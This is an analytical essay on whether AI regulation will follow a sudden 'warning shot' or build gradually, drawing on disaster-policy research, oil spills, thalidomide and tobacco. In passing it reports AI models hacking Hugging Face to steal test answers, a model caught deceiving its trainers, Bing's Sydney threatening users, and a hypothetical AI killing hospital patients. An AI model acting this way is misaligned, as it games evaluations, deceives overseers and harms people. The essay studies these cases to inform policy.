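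Supporters of the gradual view can reply that lower levels of government may steadily pass laws on an issue even while the national government neglects it. American cities and states restricted smoking long before Congress gave a federal agency broad power over tobacco, and the state chatbot laws may follow the same pattern.

The gradual growth of state laws is a good answer to the charge that nothing will happen, but a weaker one to the worry about slow harm. The chatbot laws were prompted partly by notorious incidents, not only by slow harm. A state can protect children from a chatbot, but Kulveit and colleagues think only international coordination could stop countries from competing to hand more decisions to AI. Congress could also preempt many state laws at once, quickly undoing rules that took years to build up.

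### What each claim predicts

If AI policy builds up gradually, binding rules should keep appearing even in years without a notorious incident, and they should follow complaints and lawsuits more closely than headlines. Most new rules should extend or copy older ones. States and courts should usually act first, with Congress later adopting the rules they have developed. Rules should be most detailed where injured people can complain or sue, as with children's safety, and least detailed on losing control of frontier models. A long standstill followed by a burst of unfamiliar rules soon after a disaster would count against this view, especially if there was little pressure for them beforehand.

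Evidence that policy builds up gradually would not show that harm does too. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, labour's share of output will fall as AI takes over more work, even while the economy grows. If AI came to do most work and labour's share stayed near 60 per cent, that would be strong evidence against their argument. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is harder to test. It implies that failures will spread more easily between sectors over time and that recoveries will get harder. But a society that keeps recovering from small shocks could be robust, or it could be like the banks before their reserves ran too low.

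## The case that a shock will be wasted or come too late

A slow harm can pass unnoticed, as the shrinking bank reserves did. A sudden disaster is harder to miss, but people can still misread it or react too late. Critics of waiting for a warning shot make two claims. The weaker one is that an event does nothing unless people already have a view of AI that lets them interpret it. If only this claim is true, campaigners can make a future shock effective by explaining the danger beforehand. The stronger claim is that no plausible event will meet all the conditions for an adequate response, which would mean that campaigners can't rely on a shock at all.

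### People have to know what they are looking at

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines a disaster in intensive care to illustrate the weaker claim. An AI that runs life-support machines decides that killing patients would minimise cost and suffering, and several thousand die. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next such story worries them less.

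Elmore thinks an event will move people to act only if they already know that something like it would mean AI is dangerous. They must also recognise it quickly and see what to do next. She gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She knew the debate about whether machines could master language, so she understood at once what a fluent chatbot implied, and within months she had left a job in another field to start PauseAI US. About 100 million people were using ChatGPT within two months of its release, and very few did anything similar.

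Experts can also fail to agree that a warning has arrived. According to Elmore, people in AI safety used to agree that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be the moment to stop. When an Anthropic experiment found such behaviour, they argued about whether it was the case they had imagined.

The public reaction to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 shows how a warning can be wasted. The chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. A Microsoft executive treated the threats as a bug to patch, and other people set them to music. In 2024, the writer Gwern argued in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An AI that tries to do harm and fails will usually look incompetent, and people will find its threats as funny as a small child's. People who hear about a near miss can conclude that the danger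 is real, or that it must be exaggerated because nothing bad happened. Those with a reason to carry on will prefer the second conclusion. In the thread *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Gwern added that people identify warning shots only in retrospect. By Gwern's count, at least eight nuclear accidents besides Chernobyl and Fukushima were worse than Three Mile Island, and few people today could name any of them.

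July's Hugging Face breach only partly fits Gwern's account, because it did not look incompetent. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes a multistep plan to steal the answers to a test, carried out through tens of thousands of automated actions. But observers did read the breach in opposite ways. A former British AI official told Common Dreams that it was "a quintessential warning shot", while Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thought the real lesson was that self-serving hype pushes regulators toward the wrong fixes. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the hack was new, so it is unclear why this one made an impression when earlier ones hadn't.

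The weaker claim is plausible but hard to disprove, because whenever an event leads to action, the claim's defenders can say that people must have been prepared. Elmore's hospital story may make the problem look harder than it is, because the deaths in it happen in many places and have many apparent causes. In July, by contrast, OpenAI identified its own models as the cause within a week of Hugging Face's announcement.

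### Eight conditions for an adequate response

Critics who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what we know now |
| Timely | It comes while governments can still prevent a catastrophe |
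| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment and don't have time to get used to it |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them reconsider their beliefs |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Response available | A worked-out policy has well-placed advocates, and easier remedies have already failed |

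The critics apply the first seven conditions to several scenarios. They leave out the eighth because it depends little on the event itself.

One of their scenarios, an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, is clearly likely and could easily come in time. Hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015, before capable AI agents existed, and in 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent had done most of the work. Defenders might use AI to find and fix weaknesses first, but they would have to protect everything from water supplies to banks.

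People would react viscerally to a cyberattack if it disrupted daily life. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, led to panic buying and queues for petrol, although the hackers never reached the pipeline's control systems. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more sophisticated but left little impression on people outside the security field.

It is more doubtful that AI attacks would be sudden or surprising. If attacks get steadily worse, there might never be one that causes sudden alarm. Experts and film-makers have also predicted such attacks for years, so an attack would surprise people only if it did unusual damage or showed that AI was much more capable than they had thought.

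Investigators can sometimes show that AI was involved in an attack. When hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies, the speed at which the hackers' code changed revealed that they had used AI. But when an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody could immediately confirm whether AI was involved.

Backlash is the condition this scenario is least likely to meet. AI companies would say that defenders need better AI, as Anthropic did after the 2025 campaign. If a hostile state were behind the attack, the public would probably blame that state rather than the technology. The Hugging Face breach hints at the same pattern. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, one result was that Nvidia launched a new industry alliance.

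A pandemic engineered with AI would be far more visceral but harder to attribute. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI might look natural. Investigators could identify the culprit from an AI company's records, unless the attacker had spread the work across several accounts or used a model that nobody monitors. Governments would also want to use AI to fight the disease, which would weaken any backlash.

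The critics call it "quite plausible" that no warning shot will produce an appropriate response, but they don't claim that none can. Their verdict also depends on what they want governments to do. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would need much less backlash than a halt to frontier development, but it probably wouldn't count as a success on this checklist.

An event can surprise people even if they have prepared for it, as Elmore says they must. The timing of ChatGPT's release surprised her, but she already knew what it would mean. Campaigners still face a trade-off, because the more precisely they predict a disaster, the less it will surprise the people who listened.

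### Why a clear warning may come too late

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt for a more basic reason that a warning will be both clear and early. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written for the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree with Kokotajlo that an AI powerful enough to take over would be unlikely to try and fail. They conclude that any disaster humanity survives will come from a much weaker system, and that companies can blame it on something other than superintelligence. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a bioweapon, the AI's developer might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

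This argument assumes there is little middle ground between a clumsy AI and an unstoppable one. The Hugging Face breach suggests there may be some, because the models behind it were highly skilled but didn't permanently escape human control.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares had already used COVID-19 to test how governments respond to a shock. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to practise on pandemic policy, for example by seeking a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. He thought this should be far easier than restraining AI, because only a handful of researchers wanted to do the work and a pandemic had just killed millions. By late 2022, he judged that such efforts had achieved "approximately nothing". The record since then is slightly better, in that the US government seemed inclined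 in 2025 to stop funding the research, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, but countries were barely coordinating.

In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's post, Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. Another commenter suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Others doubted that such successes would carry over to AI. One recalled a researcher's finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them", and many people want AI.

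Two participants in that discussion gave rough numbers. One of them, the forecaster elifland, estimated a 75 per cent chance of at least one warning shot, a 50 per cent chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for it, a 35 per cent chance that they could get the plan carried out, and a 5 per cent chance that the plan would then make the difference between catastrophe and a good future. The product is 0.66 per cent. The last figure lowers it most, and reflects how hard elifland thinks the problem of AI risk is. The first three alone give about a 13 per cent chance that a shock occurs and a good plan is carried out in response.

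Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot much less likely than Soares did, at under 10 per cent, but much more useful. If one happened, he gave it an 80 per cent chance of making the field more cautious, and a 70 per cent chance that this caution would then be enough. He expected the change to come mainly from AI researchers and companies, and largely agreed with Soares about governments. Neither forecast therefore gives much support to plans that depend on a shock moving legislators.

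Even a clear warning could come too late. Another pessimist suggested that a shock might come six weeks before catastrophe rather than six years. Even for a shock decades before the most dangerous AI, this writer guessed an 85 per cent chance of no major effect, a 12 per cent chance of making things much worse and a 3 per cent chance of making them much better. On this view, a good response takes more than fear, and a shock can't supply the rest. The writer called the figures very unreliable, and they are best read as a statement of attitude.

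Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless allow that a prepared group could exploit a small disaster. The Iraq War is a precedent. American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with them. This concession puts Yudkowsky and Soares closer to the weaker claim than their pessimism suggests.

### When shocks have led to international agreements

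Norman compared four historical events to find out when warning shots have led governments to sign international agreements. He chose events that were well documented, often came up in debates about AI, and differed in how much cooperation followed.

| Event | International result | Norman's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | No harm crossed a border |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A binding treaty in 1987 | Institutions and substitute chemicals were ready, and the industry had dropped its opposition |
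| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout had an obvious source and crossed borders, and a trusted agency could draft treaties |
| COVID-19 | A treaty in 2025, without the United States or direct enforcement powers | Governments were rivals and disputed the virus's origin |

Norman's conditions for agreement include cross-border harm, aligned political interests, ready solutions, a clear cause and an existing institution. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so governments didn't have to create a forum that both sides of the Cold War would trust.

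Four cases are too few to show which of five conditions matter most, and Norman warns that the conditions overlap. After governments sign an agreement, it is also easy to conclude that their interests were aligned. COVID-19 does show that cross-border harm and an existing institution aren't enough, since the pandemic did great harm across borders and the World Health Organization already existed.

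The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because governments had already signed conventions after Chernobyl and had less left to agree on.

AI falls short on most of these conditions. If an AI system crashed a financial market, investigators might not be able to tell whether the model, the company using it or an attacker was responsible. No international AI body has the IAEA's mix of expertise and diplomatic standing, and the leading powers are competing. Norman thinks narrow responses to particular incidents are more likely than a single comprehensive agreement.

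### How partial failures can add up

The best reply to the stronger claim is that no single event has to meet every condition. Norman's own cases support this, because an accident that produced no treaty still contributed to the response to the next one. Within nine months of Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, operators around the world used that institute as the model for an international association.

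Katja Grace (2021) doubts that people usually wait for one decisive alarm. She describes a video of a rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment in which a real fire alarm also rang, but people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats. Grace thinks concern normally grows as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Political campaigns can also build gradually. A commenter on Soares's post noted that activists often expect a major reform to take six to ten years and many failures.

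Repeated shocks can also make an adequate response likely, even if any single shock probably won't produce one. If each had a one in ten chance of doing so, and they were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But real shocks affect one another. Later shocks are more likely to succeed if earlier ones leave behind better institutions and more informed officials, and less likely if people become used to AI failures, as Gwern expects.

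Shocks that point to different dangers may not build on one another. *Warning shots*, the essay that used Sputnik as its model, notes that Americans in 1957 shared one fear, of the Soviet Union, while protesters at a London rally in early 2026 worried about everything from human extinction to the future of creativity. Learning from partial failures also takes time. Seven years passed between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the gap between a partial failure and a disaster may be shorter with AI.

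The months after the Hugging Face breach offer some support for both sides. In September, public warnings from Anthropic insiders alarmed Congress even though there had been no new disaster, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The breach may have made those warnings easier to believe. Four days later, though, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Congress nor President Trump was rushing to act.

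### Evidence that would separate the two claims

An unprepared legislature that ignores a shock fits both claims, so the muted reaction to Sydney doesn't show which is right. Comparing how prepared and unprepared people respond to the same event would be more useful. CeSIA's count of the 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control is a starting point. If the weaker claim is right, members who had spoken up before the July breach should have been more likely than other members to back limits on frontier models after it, and by a wider margin than before. A better test would be to brief a random selection of officials now and compare their reactions to the next incident with those of the rest.

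To test the stronger claim, we would have to see what well-prepared officials do after a vivid disaster that everyone attributes to AI. If they only tightened network security or paid for more defensive AI, that would strongly support the claim. Binding limits on frontier development, if they came early enough to matter, would be strong evidence against it.

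## How often disasters change agendas and laws

Nobody has yet compared how briefed and unbriefed officials react to an AI disaster, but since the 1990s political scientists have counted what governments did after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills, wars and epidemics. Their counts distinguish three stages: whether an event gets attention, whether a law follows, and whether the law changes what people do. Some events drop out at each stage, although none of the main studies follows the same disasters through all three.

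### What earthquakes had that hurricanes lacked

In *After Disaster*, the book that defined focusing events, Birkland also tried to explain why some disasters attract more political attention than others, and concluded that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. Birkland's lecture slides in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005) list the factors the book tested: press coverage, deaths and damage, how widely the harm spread, how many people and groups came forward to discuss the event, and their attitude to existing policy. Testimony to congressional committees showed what those people wanted to discuss.

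In *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, Reda quotes Birkland's finding that the disasters that affect the most people do not necessarily put the most pressure on politicians. An earthquake creates much more pressure than an equally damaging hurricane for rules that would limit the damage next time.

Birkland's main explanation is that earthquake policy has organised advocates. Between disasters, seismologists and structural engineers kept asking for a national safety programme. Witnesses at hearings about a particular earthquake mostly discussed relief for the victims, but at general earthquake hearings they discussed the national programme. Witnesses on hurricanes discussed relief at both kinds of hearing. Reda reports that Birkland found "no discernible advocacy coalition" for hurricane policy. Without one, Congress tended to hand out money after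 each storm and do little else.

In California, advocates may have had much to do with whether earthquakes led to laws. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 killed about 3,000 people, but the city's promoters played down the danger, and Birkland lists no resulting law. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 killed about 120 people, and California passed two laws that year, one of them requiring safer school buildings. Between the two earthquakes, scientists had founded a seismological society and some cities had begun adding earthquake provisions to their building codes. It also helped that the 1933 damage was so close to Los Angeles that promoters found it hard to deny.

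These experts later used disasters in other countries too. California passed two earthquake laws in 1986 in response to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. Congress passed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977, thirteen years after the Alaskan earthquake that first prompted the idea of a national policy. Birkland partly credits President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, and a belief that scientists were getting close to predicting earthquakes. Congress didn't create an equivalent programme for windstorms until 2004, and modelled it on the earthquake programme.

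Besides advocates, differences between the hazards help explain why earthquakes have changed policy more than hurricanes have. Earthquakes strike without warning, which makes people dread them more, and large ones keep hitting the same state. Hurricanes give people time to evacuate, and their damage is scattered. Engineers can make a building withstand shaking, but reducing hurricane damage often means stopping people from building where they want to. Birkland thinks only one storm, Hurricane Andrew, changed state policy as much as the big earthquakes did. After it devastated part of Florida in 1992, the state revised its building code and set up a catastrophe fund, even though few organised experts were pushing for hurricane policy. A destructive enough event can therefore partly make up for a lack of advocates.

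AI has a community of safety researchers who can keep promoting a proposal between incidents, as the seismologists did. But a halt to frontier development is more like a ban on building near the coast than a stronger wall, because it would require people to give up something they want.

### Which disasters reach Europe's leaders

Birkland's work explains why some disasters get more attention than others, but not what share of them get any. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, measured that share for the European Council, the body in which the EU's heads of government meet. Alexandrova compiled a list of 4,725 potential focusing events outside the EU between 1975 and 2012. A disaster qualified if it killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, and a terrorist attack if it killed or injured at least 100. Each year of an armed conflict counted as one event. Alexandrova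 then searched the official conclusions of the Council's meetings for any mention of these events.

The leaders mentioned 97 of the events, or 2.1 per cent. They mentioned 7.2 per cent of the attacks and conflicts but only 0.5 per cent of the disasters (about 17 of 3,615). When Alexandrova controlled for the number of deaths and the location, the leaders were still more likely to mention violent events.

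The events that leaders discussed had killed about 9,600 people on average, compared with about 1,100 for the whole set, but a high death toll did not guarantee discussion. The Haitian earthquake of January 2010 killed more than 200,000 people, and the leaders' next summit dealt only with Greece's debt crisis. Twenty years earlier, leaders had issued a declaration about an Iranian earthquake with far fewer victims. Events in neighbouring countries made up 8 per cent of the whole set but 44 per cent of those that leaders discussed. Once an event was on the agenda, its closeness to the EU predicted how much space it received, but its death toll did not.

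Each event was also less likely to be mentioned in years with more events, and countries that suffered repeated disasters got less attention for each one. This counts against the expectation that frequent AI incidents will add up, because the tenth failure may attract less notice than the first. Officials can still learn from a series of events when each gets less attention, so this doesn't contradict O'Donovan's finding that policy changes as experience of several disasters accumulates.

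A 2 per cent rate would be far too low for AI disasters in general, because Alexandrova looked only at foreign events and at a body that met just a few times a year. A national parliament would surely pay more attention to a disaster at home. But the study defined attention loosely, so an expression of sympathy could count. The results suggest that leaders would take up an AI-assisted attack more readily than an AI accident of the same size. However, the disaster group combines industrial accidents with floods and earthquakes, so the results don't isolate how leaders respond to accidents caused by technology.

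### COVID-19 brought many laws but little prevention

DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, the official account of what members of Congress say, for every quarter from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They compared these counts with the number of people infected by COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, and avian and swine influenza. COVID-19 had the largest effect on mentions in both publications.

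For the other diseases, as for Birkland's earthquakes and hurricanes, more victims did not reliably mean more political attention. Avian influenza infected very few people but clearly raised attention in Congress, while the 2009 swine influenza made hundreds of thousands of people ill and had no clear effect there.

Members of Congress introduced the first COVID-19 relief bill on 4 March 2020, and it became law two days later. But the eleven laws on the pandemic that Congress passed by mid-August paid for testing, treatment and economic relief, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None of them tried to prevent another pandemic. The clearest example of learning was a modest change to emergency loans, whose terms Congress loosened after small businesses complained about the restrictions.

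DeLeo and colleagues therefore warn against treating a new law as proof that legislators have learned anything. But their study ends a few months into the pandemic, and a legislature has good reason to fund relief first during an emergency. The researchers expected that Congress would probably reform public health institutions once the crisis receded.

Their list of laws also shows how dates can mislead. It dates the introduction of the $2 trillion CARES Act, the largest of the relief laws, to January 2019, almost a year before anyone had identified the virus. That date belongs to an unrelated tax bill whose text Congress later replaced with the relief package. To find out whether a proposal existed before a disaster, we therefore have to check the earlier bill's text, not just its number.

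### When the law changes but behaviour doesn't

In *Lessons of Disaster*, published nine years after *After Disaster*, Birkland asked whether American officials had learned to reduce the damage from future disasters. This work, known as mitigation, includes stricter building codes and limits on construction in floodplains. A 2005 study that Birkland cites found that each dollar spent on mitigation saved four.

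Congress had learned a good deal, judging by the laws it passed. The Stafford Act of 1988 let the federal government give states extra money for mitigation after a disaster, equal to 10 per cent of what it gave them to repair public facilities. Congress raised the share to 15 per cent after the 1993 Midwest floods. In 2000 it raised the share to 20 per cent and created a fund for mitigation before disasters.

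From 1988 to mid-1996, however, spending on mitigation under the Stafford Act was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. States had to write mitigation plans to qualify for mitigation money, but the plans often had little to do with the projects they carried out. Until 2000, communities could get this money only after a disaster, although experts agreed that mitigation should come first. The federal flood insurance programme charged artificially low premiums, which encouraged people to build in places that flood.

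Birkland concluded that officials hadn't changed their behaviour, because they gained more politically from quick and generous relief than from preventing damage. Someone who looked only at the statutes would still have recorded three successes. Birkland's conclusion is an expert judgement rather than a count of safer buildings, and the spending figures stop before the reform of 2000.

Even promising programmes could be cancelled quickly. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped local governments and businesses prepare for disasters together. When an earthquake shook Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the project with keeping the damage small. The Bush administration ended it the same year, saying it didn't work. The project was too new to have firm evidence in its favour, and it was easy to cancel because FEMA had created it without a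 mandate from Congress. A new shock can also undo what officials learned from earlier ones. After September 11, Congress moved FEMA into a department focused on terrorism, which weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, according to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*.

International evidence, like evidence from the United States, gives little support to the idea that disasters lead to better prevention. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, used reports in which 85 governments rated their own progress in reducing disaster risk from 1 to 5. They measured how much each country's scores changed between 2007–11 and 2011–15, then checked whether countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual in the first period improved more in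 the second.

Those countries did not improve more. The relationship between disasters and policy was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their thirty-year averages. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of any country, while Japan reported none, despite the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

The governments graded themselves, so they may have exaggerated or interpreted the scale differently, and one important new law might not show up in a country's average score. All 85 countries had at least one natural disaster in the first period, so the study compares worse periods with milder ones and can't show what would happen in a country with no disasters. But about three-quarters of the governments reported progress, and being hit harder than usual didn't make this more likely. A steadier influence may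 have been responsible, such as the international programme for reducing disaster risk under which they were all reporting.

### Three disasters and the bills that came before them

The statistical studies give little detail about how a disaster changes a particular law, but two famous American successes and one failure provide some.

| | Exxon Valdez | Thalidomide | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
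| Trigger | Tanker spill in Alaska, March 1989 | News report in July 1962 about a drug that had harmed babies abroad | Explosion and spill in the Gulf of Mexico, April 2010 |
| Lag | 17 months | Under 3 months from the news report | About 6 months for the first safety rules, 6 years for the main one |
| Instrument | Statute | Statute | Agency regulations |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the proposal exist beforehand? | Yes, Congress had debated it for fourteen years | Yes, a senator had introduced it in 1961 | In part |
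| Did it last? | Yes | Yes | In part, since regulators relaxed some rules in 2019 |

The fourteen-year deadlock before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 shows that a spill alone was not enough to make Congress settle who should pay for spills. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Massachusetts and lost more than 7 million gallons of oil. Congress passed a tanker safety law in 1978 but still couldn't agree on liability. In 1986 it created a clean-up fund but authorised nobody to spend from it. Then the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons, and both chambers eventually passed the final version of the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against.

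The act activated the existing fund, increased shipowners' liability and required tankers to have double hulls. The double-hull requirement wasn't entirely new, as President Carter had proposed double bottoms for new tankers in 1977. The disaster therefore affected the law's timing much more than its content, though it probably also made the law stricter, because the industry was in a weak position to ask for concessions. Spills after the Exxon Valdez also contributed. Three vessels spilled oil in American waters within about a day in June 1989, and another tanker fouled Californian beaches the following February.

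The bill had stalled partly over preemption. Some legislators wanted a single federal liability rule, while others wanted states to be free to set stricter ones. The final act let states keep their stricter rules. Congress is now divided over the same issue for AI. The oil case suggests that a shock can settle it in favour of the states, though we can't tell from one case whether it usually will.

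Thalidomide had even less to do with the content of the law that followed it. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 and introduced a bill in 1961, largely because he thought medicines cost too much. By June 1962 a Senate committee had removed most of the bill's stronger provisions. The following month, after a tip from Kefauver's staff, the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed a strengthened bill that October.

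The harm had built up gradually. Doctors in West Germany and elsewhere had been giving thalidomide to pregnant women since the late 1950s, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects before its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. The United States largely had a near miss, although some Americans had taken the drug in trials. A newspaper story led Congress to treat several years of injuries abroad as a single event, and the senator who benefited had helped make that happen.

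The most important part of the 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug works before they sell it. The thalidomide case was about safety, and the FDA had kept the drug off the market under a 1938 safety law. Some provisions responded to the case, including tighter rules for testing experimental drugs on patients. But the effectiveness requirement came from Kefauver's earlier campaign, while his proposals to lower prices were dropped. The requirement is still central to American drug approval, and the FDA later used it to act against about a thousand older products. The Hugging Face breach could therefore help to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, even though the Act is a poor fit for the breach.

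Congress passed no major safety law after Deepwater Horizon, although the disaster was severe and highly visible. The explosion killed eleven workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days while cameras broadcast the leak from the seabed. The well released at least twelve times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. In July 2010 the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that included new drilling safety rules, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress also did not raise the $75 million limit that the Oil Pollution Act had set on a company's liability for economic damage from offshore spills. Its main response was a 2012 law that sent most of the resulting water pollution fines to the Gulf states. That response looks much more like the relief that follows hurricanes than the rules that followed the Exxon Valdez.

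Regulators did much more. The Interior Department broke up the agency that had both collected money from drilling and policed its safety. The department also issued new rules on well design and workplace safety in autumn 2010, and a broader rule on preventing blowouts in 2016. The Trump administration relaxed parts of that rule in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them in 2023. Counting only statutes would miss most of the response to Deepwater Horizon, though the regulators' changes were easier to reverse than statutes would have been.

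The reasons Congress failed to act are unclear. The House bill had a 2009 predecessor, but that bill covered energy and public land more broadly, and members added much of the safety material after the explosion. Congress had not already agreed on how to make drilling safer. Many jobs on the Gulf coast depended on drilling, so local politicians resented the government's temporary ban on deepwater wells. BP had also agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, which made legislation less urgent, and regulators could already act without a new law. Any of these factors might explain the outcome, and together they suggest that having a proposal ready is useful but not enough to get a law passed.

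### Laws "written in blood"

To find out how often disasters produce rules, we have to start with a set of disasters, including the ones that changed nothing, and look at what followed each. People who work in safety often say that their rules are "written in blood", meaning that each one exists because somebody died. That may be accurate, but it is very little evidence of how often deaths lead to rules, because it leaves out the deaths that didn't lead to one.

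The difference can be enormous. Suppose that 200 disasters lead to four laws. Someone who studies the laws will find a disaster behind all four, and may conclude that disasters are very good at producing legislation. Someone who studies the disasters will find that 2 per cent of them produced any. In the language of probability, the chance of a law given a disaster is

P(law | disaster) = P(disaster | law) × P(law) ÷ P(disaster).

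If disasters are much more common than laws, only a small share of disasters will lead to a law, even if every law was prompted by a disaster.

In Alexandrova's data, only about one in fifty crises was mentioned at a European summit, even though more than half of the summits discussed at least one. The share of summits makes crises seem to dominate European politics, but estimating what will happen after the next disaster requires the share of crises that were mentioned.

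Coincidence adds to the problem. Alexandrova's events average about 124 a year, or more than two a week, so almost any law will come soon after a disaster, and its sponsor will usually have one to cite.

Historians' choice of cases also makes disasters look more influential. Birkland's slides list six American earthquakes, each of which he says triggered a change in policy. These cases help explain how earthquakes change policy, but they can't show how often, because Birkland chose them for what followed. The Exxon Valdez spill and thalidomide have the same drawback, since both are famous partly for the laws they helped to pass, while few people remember the Argo Merchant oil spill.

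Counting how many disasters led to new laws can understate their influence. Some of the events in a large database needed no new law because existing rules had worked well enough. A simple count also treats each disaster separately, so it would list the Argo Merchant spill as producing no liability law, even if the spill helped keep the proposal alive until 1989. Nohrstedt and colleagues avoided part of this problem by adding up several years of disasters in each country, and they included the many countries where little changed. They still found no link between disasters and better policy.

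For AI, the simplest protection against this bias is to list incidents before anyone knows which will lead to laws. The list would have to include the dull ones, and researchers would have to check years later which rules were still in force.

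## How governments have responded to slow harms

Researchers can list disasters before anyone knows which will lead to laws. Slow harms are harder to list this way because they enter the record only once somebody has measured them. Tobacco, leaded petrol, ozone depletion and climate change are a biased sample of slow harms because all four are famous and led to binding rules somewhere. They can show how long governments took to act and what prompted them to act, but not how often slow harms are never regulated.

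In the table, a rule counts as serious if it forced an industry to change what it made, sold or advertised. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

| | Tobacco in the US | Leaded petrol in the US | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strong evidence | 1950, studies linking smoking to lung cancer | 1965, a finding that people carried far more lead than was natural | 1974, a paper on how CFCs could destroy ozone | 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences report |
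| First serious binding rule | 1970, ban on broadcast advertising | 1973, limits on lead in petrol | 1978, US ban on most CFC spray cans; 1987, Montreal Protocol | 2005, EU cap on industrial emissions |
| Lag | 20 years | 8 years, or 49 from the first deaths | 4 years and 13 years | 26 years |
| Main trigger | An official report, later lawsuits | A device that lead ruined | Science, industry's change of position and the Antarctic hole | Scientific reports and treaty talks |
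| Instrument | Statute, later a legal settlement | Agency regulation | Agency regulation, then a treaty | Treaty, then EU law |
| Did the proposal exist beforehand? | Yes | Yes, some places had banned it in the 1920s | Yes | In part |
| Did it last? | Yes, and later rules went further | Yes, and a full ban followed in 1996 | Yes, and governments tightened it | Yes in the EU, but US rules have changed with the president |

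### Tobacco companies and their own documents

In 1950, studies by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain found that hospital patients with lung cancer were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. American cigarette companies disputed the evidence in a 1954 advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers and promised to pay for more research. An executive at one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, described doubt as "our product" in 1969.

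The US Congress did not act on smoking until an official report prompted it to. In January 1964, a committee advising the Surgeon General reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Congress passed a labelling law the next year, but the law required only a mild caution on each packet and stopped states from demanding a stronger one. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The ban also led to the loss of most of the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to run since 1967 to balance the advertisements, which gave tobacco companies a reason not to fight it very hard.

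Smokers who sued tobacco companies almost always lost, because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. This began to change in 1994. In April, seven chief executives told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Weeks later, an anonymous source sent thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a researcher in California. The papers included a 1963 memo in which the company's lawyer called nicotine addictive. Mississippi sued the industry that May for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was much less useful against a state suing over its own costs.

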